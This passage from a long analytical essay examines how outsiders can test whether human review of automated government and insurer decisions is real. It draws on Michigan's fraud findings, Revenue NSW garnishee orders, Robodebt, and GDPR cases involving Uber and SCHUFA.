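Suppose the cases the computer sent to investigators were as unreliable as those it decided alone, with 85 in every 100 wrong and 15 right. For 44 per cent of the surviving findings to be wrong, the investigators would have had to dismiss about 73 of the 85 wrong cases, leaving about 12 wrong findings for every 15 correct ones. That would be an impressive catch rate of 86 per cent, and it would mean that they dismissed about 62,000 cases while confirming 22,589.

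Alternatively, the investigators may have dismissed almost nothing, and the computer may have sent them stronger cases. For example, claimants who had answered the agency's questions might have been more likely to get an investigator, who would then have had more information than the computer did. In that case, the catch rate could be close to zero, and the whole difference would come from how the agency sorted the cases. The number of referrals that investigators dismissed would settle most of this, but the agency's announcement does not include it.

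The categories were not stable. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported about 28,000 findings with "some level of staff involvement" and just over 20,000 made by the computer alone. By August the first group had shrunk to 22,589 and the second had nearly doubled. The agency may have found more cases, or decided that some staff involvement was too slight to count. If it moved weak findings out of the staff group, that group's error rate would have fallen even though the investigators' work had not changed.

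The May announcement is more revealing about the investigators because it gives reasons for the reversals. By then the agency had rechecked 14,454 findings that had involved staff and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5 per cent. Wage averaging caused 72 per cent of the reversals. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. For example, a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Averaging turns her $6,000 into about $460 a week for all 13 weeks, so she seems to have hidden wages in every week she claimed.

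An investigator who applied the same rule would have confirmed the finding, however carefully he read the file. Human review cannot be expected to catch a mistake that the agency has built into both its software and its staff instructions. He could have caught the mistake by asking the employer for the weekly figures, though the agency says employers often do not comply.

Other reversals are harder to excuse. In 5 per cent, or about 340 cases, the agency found that it had not overpaid the person. A fraud finding requires an overpayment, so checking for one should have been the first step. In another 15 per cent, or about 1,000 cases, the agency reached the claimant during the later review and got new information. An earlier attempt might have produced the same information, but it is unclear from the announcement whether investigators had tried.

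Reversal also did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. It reversed wage-averaging cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, so a few people who had committed fraud probably benefited. The error rates of 85 and 44 per cent therefore measure findings that the agency could not support, and some of those accusations may have been true. An unsupported accusation is still a serious error for someone facing a fraud penalty.

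Since August 2015, the agency says, only trained staff have decided whether a claimant committed fraud. Michigan offered this as the remedy, and it was clearly an improvement on a computer process that was wrong 85 per cent of the time. But the 44 per cent error rate was for findings in which staff had already taken part.

### When the score is wrong

The Michigan comparison is weak because the agency did not randomly assign cases to the computer or to an investigator. A software fault can partly solve this problem. If it gives some people the wrong score, and the reviewers do not know which, an outsider can compare how reviewers treated the wrong and right scores.

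*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines whether reviewers changed outcomes at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, the county's software uses administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. A hotline worker then decides whether to send an investigator to the family. For the highest scores the default is to investigate, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval. After the tool came into use in 2016, a technical fault made it miscalculate some inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high for some families and too low for others. The researchers compared the scores workers saw with the scores the software should have produced.

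Suppose that 100 families had a displayed score of 18 that was correct, and another 100 had a displayed score of 18 that should have been 8. Workers who simply followed the displayed score would have investigated both groups equally often. If workers investigated 70 families in the first group and 50 in the second, something other than the displayed score must have caused the difference.

The researchers found such a difference. Workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The researchers also found that the tool had changed workers' decisions overall. So workers considered the score without deferring to it completely, which is roughly what an operator means, or should mean, by human review of a recommendation.

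Families with faulty scores may have differed from the others, since the fault depended on what was in their records. But this could produce a false result only if workers reacted to some difference between the families that had nothing to do with the merits of the case, which is possible but fairly unlikely. A more important limit is that the result describes the workers as a group. Some of them may have followed the screen every time, and even in the invented example workers investigated half of the families whose scores were far too high.

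Allegheny's workers could also check the software against independent information, because they had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's history. By former doctors' accounts, the Cigna doctors who signed batches of PxDx denials had only a list of codes. The Allegheny finding is therefore good evidence that people can catch a program's mistakes when they have independent information, but it is not evidence that they do so without it.

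Few outsiders will get case-by-case records like these, but a simpler version of the test needs only monthly totals. Suppose a council's software normally makes the wrong recommendation in 2 per cent of cases, and a faulty update raises this to 12 per cent for one month. Reviewers who consider each case should reject noticeably more recommendations that month. If their override rate stays at 0.6 per cent, they caught at most one in twenty of the software's errors. A requester can ask for incident reports about the software together with monthly override counts. Operators usually defend a low override rate by saying that the system is right, but they cannot say this about a month in which they have admitted a fault.

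A sudden rise in overrides would support the operator's claim that people reviewed the decisions. Most methods that outsiders use can only show that review was missing, so an operator with conscientious staff has a good reason to publish its override figures.

### What reversal rates leave open

Private insurers rarely disclose override rates, so their critics tend to rely on the results of appeals. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the complaint in the Lokken case alleges that about 90 per cent of the appealed UnitedHealth denials linked to nH Predict were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. The lawsuit's widely quoted "90% error rate" is based on the reversal rate.

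The two figures together imply much less than that. Of 100,000 denials, 200 would lead to an appeal, and patients would win 180 of those. Nobody has checked the other 99,800. If all of them were correct, the insurer made 180 wrong denials, or 0.18 per cent. If all of them were wrong, it made 99,980, or 99.98 per cent. In general:

*lowest possible share of wrong denials = appeal rate × reversal rate*

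*highest possible share = 1 − appeal rate × (1 − reversal rate)*

The 90 per cent figure would be right if patients who appealed were as likely to have been wrongly denied as patients who did not. They may have been more likely, because people with a strong case or a doctor willing to help have more reason to appeal. They may also have been less likely, because patients who are very ill, confused or without family may be the worst served by an early discharge and the least able to contest it. The two figures do not favour either explanation.

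The range narrows as more people appeal. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients and doctors appealed about 12 per cent of denials, and more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. The share of wrong denials was therefore between 9.6 and about 98 per cent. The upper end is still useless, but the lower end means that at least 300,000 of that year's 3.2 million denials were overturned on appeal. This is stronger evidence than the complaint's 90 per cent reversal rate because the share of denials appealed was 60 times as large.

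Both calculations treat a reversal as proof that the denial was wrong. Insurers can answer that appeals often succeed because the doctor sends records that were missing the first time. An operator could test this by breaking down its reversals by reason, as Michigan did. New information accounted for 15 per cent of Michigan's reversals, and information that reached the agency after its decision accounted for another 7.5 per cent. More than three-quarters were for other reasons. If an insurer published the same breakdown, outsiders could exclude the reversals that depended on new records and focus on those in which a second reviewer disagreed with the first on the same file.

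Comparing reversal rates between companies could show whether the software made a difference, but the available comparison is inconclusive. HEALTH CARE un-covered recounts that federal investigators found about 95 per cent of appealed denials of skilled nursing stays ended in approval, against 97 per cent for requests that naviHealth had handled. A gap of two points is little evidence that naviHealth's tool made a difference. Nearly everyone who appeals this kind of denial may win.

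The only sure way to learn about denials that nobody appealed is to re-examine some of them. Michigan's review covered 62,784 fraud findings, all against people who had not appealed. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that the agency reversed 70 per cent of them and had to refund about $21 million. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41 per cent of the agency's decisions that reached them, but that figure covers every kind of decision, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Still, an operator would have been badly wrong in Michigan to treat the absence of an appeal as a sign that the claimant accepted the decision.

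### A rise in denials

The Senate subcommittee that examined the records of UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS reported its findings in October 2024. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 per cent of prior authorization requests for post-acute care (rehabilitation and nursing after a hospital stay) in 2020, 16.3 per cent in 2021 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. The company was automating parts of the process during these years. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS each refused post-acute care at about three times their overall denial rates, and Humana did so at more than 16 times its overall rate.

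UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care thus more than doubled in two years. Its patients can hardly have become half as much in need of rehabilitation in that time, so something on the company's side almost certainly changed. But a rise in denials could come from several sources, and only some of them involve reviewers who stopped weighing cases:

| What may have changed | What the reviewers would be doing |
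|---|---|
| The software's recommendations carried more weight | Approving refusals they would once have questioned |
| The software sent more requests to reviewers | Reading files as before, but more of them |
| The company tightened its criteria | Applying stricter rules, perhaps conscientiously |
| The software found evidence that reviewers used to miss | Reading better-prepared files |
| Hospitals sent different requests | Nothing new |

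The choice of 2020 as the starting point also matters because insurers suspended some prior authorization requirements early in the pandemic, so that year's rate may have been unusually low. The ninefold rise in refusals of skilled nursing care is less open to this objection because it starts from 2019, before the pandemic, although a large multiple can also come from a very small starting rate.

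A more convincing version would compare parts of the business that got the software at different times. Suppose denial rates rise from 11 to 23 per cent in plans that adopt it, and from 11 to 17 per cent over the same months in plans that have not yet adopted it. Six of the twelve percentage points would probably come from pandemic effects, new criteria or anything else that affected both groups, and the other six from the software. The insurers know when and where they introduced each tool, so they could do this calculation much more easily than a Senate committee.

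Even that would show only that the software changed outcomes. Allegheny's hotline workers also changed their decisions when their tool arrived, but they still resisted it when it was wrong. To learn whether UnitedHealthcare's doctors also resisted their software's errors, someone would have to sample the refusals and check how many the patients' records support. The subcommittee recommended steps in that direction, urging Medicare to collect prior authorization data by type of service and to audit insurers whose denials rise sharply. Auditors can request the patient records that a table of denial rates leaves out.

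## Inquiries by ombudsmen and regulators

An ombudsman who doubts that anyone is considering the cases can question the agency. In the Australian state of New South Wales, the Ombudsman can serve a formal notice asking an agency for documents and information. Ombudsman staff can also agree on a written description of a system with the agency that runs it, then ask barristers whether such a system is lawful. A reporter can hire a barrister too, but will rarely have facts that the operator has accepted. The Ombudsman has to investigate in private and let the agency respond before publishing adverse comments about it, which gives the agency some protection.

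The method is easiest to follow in the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024), a report to the state parliament about the tax and debt agency that takes unpaid fines from people's bank accounts.

### Complaints about empty accounts

A garnishee order tells someone who owes money to a debtor to pay the creditor instead. When a bank receives one, it takes the money out of the debtor's account. In the past only courts could make these orders, but Revenue NSW has been able to make its own for unpaid fines since 1998. The agency sends at least three notices about the fine, but gives no specific warning before the bank takes the money.

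Revenue NSW issued 6,905 orders in the 2010–11 financial year and 1,517,748 in 2017–18. People told the Ombudsman they had found out about the orders at the supermarket till, or when they could not buy a ticket home. Many did not dispute the fine. Some said that when they asked for help, Revenue NSW staff suggested borrowing from family. Complaints that the Ombudsman could act on rose from 38 in 2011–12 to 220 in 2014–15.

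According to the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW case study* (2021), neither the complainants nor the Ombudsman's office knew at first that software was issuing the orders that emptied people's accounts. This is probably common, because people can't tell from their accounts whether a clerk or a program took the money, so ombudsmen would seldom hear of automation if they waited for complaints about it. The hardship caused by the orders was enough to justify a formal investigation, which began in March 2016. The Ombudsman's staff learned how much Revenue NSW had automated while they were asking about refunds and protection for vulnerable people.

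During that investigation, Revenue NSW told banks to leave a minimum amount in each account and began using a machine-learning model to exclude people who were likely to be vulnerable. In December 2018 the Ombudsman also suggested that it get outside legal advice on whether the law allowed it to automate the orders, but Revenue NSW did not do so. In March 2019 it added a step in which an officer approved the orders, and it later told the Ombudsman that this removed any legal doubt.

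The Ombudsman closed the investigation in May 2019, by which time complaints had fallen sharply. When his office followed up in November, it learned that Revenue NSW had obtained no legal advice, so it decided to get its own. It first agreed a statement of facts with Revenue NSW, so that the agency could not easily claim afterwards that the barristers had misunderstood the system. The statement described the system's design in detail, but it could not show what an officer was thinking when she approved a list.

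A second investigation began in June 2023, after a further legal opinion. It found that Revenue NSW had also used the system to collect other debts, such as unpaid ambulance bills, between 2018 and 2020.

### A version in which nobody decided

From January 2016, a program applied rules to a database of people with unpaid fines and listed those whose bank accounts Revenue NSW would try to garnishee. Each night the system sent the banks an electronic file, typically with thousands of names. Nobody had to consider or approve a garnishee order before it went out. Revenue NSW pointed out that staff could intervene at earlier stages, such as data entry.

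The Fines Act allows the head of Revenue NSW, or an official acting for him, to make an order against a person "only if satisfied" that the law authorises enforcement against them. Because software cannot be satisfied of anything, a human must make this judgment. The state's Solicitor General, its senior legal adviser, said this requires an "active intellectual process", citing a 2017 immigration case. The barristers whom the Ombudsman consulted agreed that a person had to go through a process of reasoning.

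How much thought this standard requires depends on what the law asks the official to decide. Under the Fines Act, the official mainly has to be satisfied that the person received the enforcement notice, has not paid, and has already faced sanctions such as a suspended driving licence, unless those were unavailable. A conscientious official could settle these points quickly. The official does not have to ask whether the person will be able to buy food next week, although a different law might require that.

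The first version clearly failed the standard. The Ombudsman could establish this from the design alone, without timing or interviewing staff, because the process had no point at which an official formed a view.

### One report for thousands of people

Until March 2019 the software sent its list straight to the banks. After that, it first produced a single Check Summary Report covering everyone on that day's list, with a spreadsheet of the underlying data. The report had a row of traffic lights. One light was green if everyone on the list was over 18 and under 70, and another if nobody on it was known to be dead. If all the lights were green, an officer approved the orders and the file went to the banks.

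The software had already applied the same rules when it chose the names. It had left out anyone aged 70 or over, so the report would find nobody of that age. The Ombudsman concluded that the lights "should logically always show green", and in practice they almost always did.

If a man with an unpaid parking fine dies on Monday and nobody tells Revenue NSW, the database will still record him as alive on Tuesday, and the software will put him on the list. The report uses the same record, so it will show no dead people and a green light. The officer cannot learn of his death from the report.

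A light could turn red because of a coding error or because the rules for the list and the report were inconsistent. Staff would then take the affected person off the list for manual review and run the report again, and the officer would approve the rest. The check could help catch software faults, which matters when a fault could affect thousands of bank accounts overnight. But it tested whether the software had followed its rules, and gave the officer no independent reason to doubt that an order was right for a particular person.

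Outsiders can look for this defect in other systems by asking the operator to describe a case in which the software would recommend action and the reviewer would stop it. If the operator can describe only malfunctions, the reviewer is checking the software rather than the cases. Revenue NSW issued more than 1.6 million orders in 2018–19, so an officer who spent a whole working day on one day's share would have had about six seconds for each, and more time would have helped little if she looked only at the lights.

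### What the lawyers disagreed about

In October 2020 James Emmett, a senior barrister, and a colleague advised the Ombudsman that the fully automated version had been unlawful and that the approval step had not fully solved the problem. Revenue NSW changed the report in May 2021 and again in early 2022, on advice from the Crown Solicitor's Office. Emmett and another colleague concluded in May 2023 that the process was still unlawful. Revenue NSW then suspended the system and consulted the Solicitor General, who advised in August 2023 that the version used since May 2022 was lawful.

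| Question | Emmett and colleagues | Solicitor General |
|---|---|---|
| May an officer decide many cases at once? | Yes, for the fines in this system | Yes, and the Act sets no limit on the number |
| Must she read each person's file? | Perhaps not, if she has reasonable grounds to think that the rest of the file would not change her mind | No |
| Must she consider seizing property or placing a charge on land instead? | Yes | No |
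| May she decide to take no action? | Probably, though with "real doubt" | No, if the legal conditions are met, apart from the Act's hardship provisions |
| May she simply follow the lights? | No | No |
| Was the latest version lawful? | No | Yes |

Both sides accepted batch approval, for reasons similar to the best defence of Cigna's bulk refusals. Under the Act, officers decide very little, and people have no right to make their case before an order. Revenue NSW could therefore group people whose situations were the same in every legally relevant respect. The lawyers disagreed about what an officer must do before treating people as the same. Emmett wanted the officer to consider what the report left out and to have a reasonable basis for ignoring it. This condition is sensible, because otherwise a batch could look uniform only because the report omitted the differences.

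The Solicitor General found no such requirement in the Act, but he warned that a court might find it "artificial" to suggest that a person could go through a mental process about thousands of people at once.

Both sides also agreed that an officer may not give "conclusive effect" to the software's output, that is, she may not approve the orders merely because the lights are green. Emmett was concerned that the process did not require her to do anything more. He thought that dividing it into a report and a human approval did not fix this if she approved the orders without reasoning of her own. The Solicitor General thought it was enough that the later report set out the legal test, explained each light and told the officer that she did not have to issue the orders.

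Part of the Solicitor General's reasoning was that Parliament was unlikely to have wanted officers to compare alternatives in every case, because there would be so many cases. The Ombudsman objected that this was circular if it relied on the current numbers, since technology that did not exist when Parliament passed the Act in 1996 had made those numbers possible. He had found no mention of garnishee orders in the minister's speech introducing the bill or in the debate that followed. The objection applies beyond fines. An agency that makes a million decisions a year through automation should not be able to cite that volume as proof that the law never required anyone to consider them individually.

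The Ombudsman nevertheless adopted the Solicitor General's view. He reasoned that only a court could settle the finer points, that an agency may reasonably rely on its state's chief legal adviser, and that the Solicitor General had been able to read Emmett's opinions, whereas Emmett had not been able to read the Solicitor General's. These are fair reasons not to condemn an agency that followed official advice, but they do not show that the officers were thinking about the cases.

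### A box that counts as evidence

Changes in early 2022 required the officer to tick a box confirming three statements, including that she was satisfied as the Act requires. In the Solicitor General's opinion, a ticked box is *prima facie* evidence that she went through the necessary process. A court would probably also infer that she had read and understood the report, and anyone who disputed either point would have to disprove it with admissible evidence.

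A person whose account Revenue NSW had emptied would find it extremely hard to rebut the presumption that the officer who approved the order did her job. The person would not know who that officer was, and would need the officer's own testimony, or perhaps a computer log showing that the report had been open for only four seconds. Even after winning, the person would still owe the fine, and Revenue NSW could still collect it. For that reason the Ombudsman thought a court challenge to the system was very unlikely, so the courts may never test the presumption.

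The Solicitor General acknowledged that an officer might tick the box without reading the report. The box does show her what she is confirming, and it makes it harder for her to claim later that she did not know. But a ticked box is little better as evidence of what she did than the medical director's name at the bottom of a denial letter.

### Three periods, three results

The Ombudsman reached a different result for each period in which Revenue NSW used the system to collect fines.

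| Period | What the officer did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to March 2019 | Nothing at the point of decision | Contrary to law |
| March 2019 to March 2022 | Approved a report that explained little of the legal test | Wrong, because the system was defective, but no finding that it was contrary to law |
| From March 2022 | Approved a fuller report and, by ticking a box, confirmed that she was satisfied | No adverse finding |

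The middle period was the hardest to judge. Revenue NSW accepted that its system had been "imperfect", but argued that a poor form does not make a decision unlawful if the person using it thinks properly. It said the Ombudsman could find the decisions unlawful only if satisfied that the officers had not deliberated. It added that the officers held the required rank, had received training and understood what the lights meant.

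The Ombudsman accepted Revenue NSW's argument. He wrote that he had "no direct evidence" to contradict it, such as testimony from officers that they routinely approved the system's output without real deliberation. He could find only that the system had not given officers a clear and complete basis for their decisions and had not properly recorded how they made them.

Revenue NSW's evidence was weak too. The officers' rank and training make it likely that they could understand the report, but do not show that they considered it. Interviews with a few officers would have helped, as would a record of how long each report stayed open, or a count of the times an officer had held back a list when every light was green. If no officer had done so in three years, it would have been hard, though not impossible, to believe that they were deliberating, since they may never have had a reason to refuse.

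The results also depended heavily on the wording of the form. An officer who spent one minute on a list in 2020 and again in 2023 would have worked the same way, but her agency would have received an adverse finding only for 2020. The newer form gave her better information, which is some reason for the difference, but nobody had shown that she used it.

In one recommendation, the Ombudsman asked Revenue NSW to ensure that anything a person had written or said about their circumstances either sent the case to a manual process or appeared in the report for the officer to read. This could make the review more substantial, because the officer would then have information that the software had not already taken into account.

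### The second question that nobody asked

*Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees Australia's federal agencies, examines a system in which officials considered each case but answered only one of the two questions the law posed. The framework sets rules for unemployed people on income support, who must apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Those who repeatedly fail to do so without a valid reason enter a "penalty zone". On their third failure there, they can lose their payment for four weeks and have to reapply.

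Before the third penalty, an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, the law required the official to impose the penalty if the person had none. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so the official also had to decide whether cancelling the benefit was the right response. For instance, someone might have missed a morning appointment without a good excuse but turned up later the same day.

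The software stayed the same. When an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the software cancelled the payment at once, before the official could consider the second question. The Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful. They affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

He reached this finding by comparing the new wording of the law with the agencies' own statements that they had not changed their processes or the automated system, so he did not need to examine the quality of anyone's work. An official might have spent an hour on a person's excuse without considering the second question. Some officials may have been generous about excuses because they thought cancellation too harsh, much as Polish counsellors picked answers to reach the profile they wanted. But the law required an open decision, which the process did not allow.

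The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the policy, had drafted the change assuming that it would only support existing practice. Its policy staff thought that its lawyers understood the automation, and its lawyers thought that the policy staff understood the new wording. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said that a meeting was "critically important". DEWR replied that processes would stay the same, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia pursued the matter.

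Both agencies had quality checks that missed the error for well over a year. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions that the law and policy did not support, but they wrongly assumed that the automated cancellations complied with both. The traffic lights at Revenue NSW were also based on a false assumption.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR paused the cancellations in July 2024, almost 10 months later, and briefed the Ombudsman's office that November. The Ombudsman criticised both delays. His investigation explained how the error happened and established that it was unlawful, but he did not discover it. People affected by an error like this are unlikely to make useful complaints, because they would have to know that someone should have considered a second question.

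The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) examined what happened to those people. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of them, compared with an average of 16 per cent of those using the employment service over roughly the same period. About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness. An official with discretion might have taken these circumstances into account.

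The second report also cast doubt on whether officials could properly answer the question they did consider. Private companies that help people find work recorded many of the missed obligations, and the Ombudsman found that they gave Services Australia too little information to investigate excuses properly. An official could have read the whole file without learning why someone had missed an appointment.

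By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received compensation totalling about $873,000, or roughly $1,450 each. The Ombudsman considered the process unfair because people who wanted to claim more had to find old records themselves, although the agencies had made the mistake. DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it (*Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report*, 2025). Its plans for 2026 would be a new promise of human review, and someone will have to check whether DEWR keeps it. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes a plan to remove automated decision-making where the law requires. DEWR also plans to consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before any payment is reduced or cancelled.

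### Robodebt and the withheld advice

An ombudsman depends heavily on what agencies hand over, as an earlier federal inquiry into Robodebt showed. Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and was a scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Software spread a person's annual income, taken from tax office records, evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. People who could not disprove the difference received a demand for repayment.

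Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake as Michigan's wage averaging, but over a whole year instead of a quarter. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry set up after a change of government, named the removal of "the human element" as a key factor in the harm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman quoted that passage in his 2025 report.

The Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in early 2017 after criticism in the media, while the scheme was on hold so that officials could fix some of its problems. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), his April 2017 report concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The New Daily (2023) gave a more cautious account, saying the report identified flaws but did not call the scheme's income averaging unlawful. The scheme resumed and continued until shortly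 after September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging broke social security law.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The Royal Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official there, did not mention this advice when she met the Ombudsman's representatives in January 2017. The department later gave the Ombudsman the advice, with an explanation suggesting that it concerned an earlier, different proposal. The Royal Commission found that Wilson knew this was false.

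In March 2026, after an investigation with more than 40 witnesses, the National Anti-Corruption Commission also found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that this was serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer her for prosecution because key admissions made to it are not admissible in criminal proceedings. The Royal Commission had also made a finding against a second official over dealings with the Ombudsman, but the anti-corruption commission cleared that person of corrupt conduct.

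Louise Macleod, a senior assistant Ombudsman, told the Royal Commission that the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had also withheld emails from her office that flagged the scheme's possible illegality. Lawyers at the hearing showed her several documents that she had never seen.

The deception does not fully excuse the Ombudsman's office. The Canberra Times quoted the Royal Commission's finding that the acting Ombudsman had taken none of the available steps to resolve whether the scheme was legal, and had left out draft text on the question that he could have included. The Royal Commission concluded that the Ombudsman's inquiry "did more harm than good" because it gave people who wanted the scheme to continue a defence against its critics. An inconclusive news report seldom has this effect because people don't treat it as official clearance.

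The NSW Ombudsman's finding about the middle period relied partly on Revenue NSW's own account of what its officers understood. No one has suggested that the agency misled him, but an ombudsman who has only an agency's account cannot easily tell whether it is honest. Documents from the time and testimony from the staff involved can help, and it took both to expose what had happened in 2017.

The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues* explains that, after the Royal Commission, the federal government proposed a bill to strengthen the Commonwealth Ombudsman's powers and give agencies a legal duty to assist him. The anti-corruption body said in 2026 that the Royal Commission's recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman had since taken effect. A duty to assist should make it riskier to withhold a document like the 2014 advice. The duty would probably not have revealed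 the jobseeker error sooner, because neither agency realised until September 2023 that there was anything to disclose.

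## European cases in which the operator must prove human involvement

In the European Union, an operator can lose a case if it has no evidence of what its officers considered, although the same lack of evidence helped Revenue NSW in New South Wales.

The difference comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, permitted by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the credit agency involved, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), treated the article as a general prohibition, which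 an operator can break even if nobody complains.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so operators can put an employee at the end of the process and argue that the article no longer applies. The EU's data protection regulators anticipated this argument in joint guidelines finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a decision still falls under Article 22 if an employee routinely applies a computer's profiles without any real influence on the result. Review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Operators should also record the degree of human involvement in their data protection impact assessment. The guidelines set no minimum review time.

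### Who has to prove it

Article 22 of the GDPR does not specify who must prove that a person took part in a decision. But Article 5(2) requires an operator to be able to demonstrate that it follows the GDPR's basic principles, including lawful processing, and the CJEU repeated this duty in the SCHUFA ruling. An operator could argue that this duty is not quite the same as a burden of proof on every disputed fact. In practice, the operator often has to prove human review anyway, because it raises the review as a defence and holds all the records.

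The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. If a court has only a one-page description of an operator's review process, the operator will lose if it must prove that somebody considered the claimant's case, but win if she must prove that nobody did. In New South Wales, by contrast, a ticked box counts as evidence of review until someone disproves it.

### Requesting one's own data

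Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can make subject access requests to private companies as well as public bodies. If the organisation has made a decision covered by Article 22, the person can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved and the consequences.

An operator that claims human review therefore has a reason to withhold this second kind of information. If the person sues over the refusal, the court has to decide whether the review was real, even though nobody has yet challenged the decision itself.

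In June 2023, in a case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the CJEU held that a customer could learn from the bank's logs when its staff had consulted his data and why, but usually not which employees had done so. For someone checking whether a promised review took place, the dates may be enough to show that nobody opened the file between the program's recommendation and the refusal letter.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

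Drivers used Article 15 in this way against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Most of the drivers worked in the UK, and one worked in Portugal. They sued in Amsterdam with support from the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases on 4 April 2023.

In one case, Uber drivers asked how the app matched them with passengers, set prices and averaged their ratings. In another, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Ola drivers asked for their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and an account of how Ola allocated trips. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time") that the court largely granted the requests for information. Human review mattered most in the third case, which four drivers brought after Uber accused them of fraud and deactivated their accounts.

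According to Personnel Today, Uber said that it had flagged the accounts because of "very specific circumstances" and that human teams had reviewed the decisions. It did not claim that software played no part. Uber had a Risk team for these reviews, which was supposed to follow up after a driver received a warning and a temporary block. The district court had accepted that the human involvement was real.

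The appeal court wanted to know more about what the Risk team did. It received no example and no figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a block and whose cases it had then decided on the basis of that conversation, according to another WageIndicator summary. The drivers in the case had lost their income without any personal contact. The court concluded that the review was "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023), one of whose members, Jacob Turner, has assisted the drivers' lawyer. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated. (The WageIndicator summary also states that every case involved meaningful human intervention. That is what the lower court found, and the other accounts agree that the appeal court rejected it.)

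A reviewer can consider a case without speaking to the driver, for example by spending an hour comparing GPS traces with fares and correctly concluding that someone had faked trips. But in a fraud case the driver's explanation is surely part of the relevant data, and a team that did talk to drivers should have been able to describe at least one conversation. Uber's failure to do so is fairly good evidence that such conversations were rare. It is much weaker evidence about how carefully the team studied the data on its screens. The court did not need to settle that question, because Uber lost for not showing enough human involvement.

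Uber may also have said little to protect trade secrets, since it argued that more detail would expose them. The court did not accept this as grounds for refusing everything. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court found that Uber had wrongly rejected the requests of three of the four drivers, but that the fourth had not shown enough to succeed. A claimant can therefore still fail for lack of proof under these rules.

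In October 2023, after the drivers had won their case, the district court found that Uber had still not properly explained its automated decisions to dismiss two of them. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU.

### When the score is the decision

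Uber ran both the software and the Risk team, but in the SCHUFA case one company produced the score and another employed the people who acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the result to banks. A bank refused a loan to an applicant whom the court calls OQ, and OQ asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

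The CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be a "decision" if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when it accepts or refuses a customer. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be "a risk of circumventing Article 22" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). SCHUFA could then refuse to explain the score on the grounds that it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

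This changes what needs to be proved when someone tests a promise of human review. Under the regulators' guidelines, the main question is whether the reviewer had real influence and considered the relevant data. Under SCHUFA, a court can ask how far the outcome depended on the score, and it may be able to answer that without knowing what the bank clerk was thinking.

Comparing refusal rates just above and just below the bank's cut-off would help show whether clerks really reviewed the applications. A high refusal rate among people with low scores would not settle the question, since careful clerks might mostly agree with the score. Suppose the bank refuses 95 per cent of applicants one point below the cut-off and 30 per cent of those one point above it. The two groups can hardly differ much in their finances, so the score almost certainly accounts for the gap. If clerks weighed each application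 and treated the score as one fact among many, the refusal rate would change gradually.

The CJEU's ruling establishes a legal test but offers no evidence about what clerks at OQ's bank did. The court did not investigate this itself. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it relied on the German court's description of the facts, which said that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

### How much an operator has to explain

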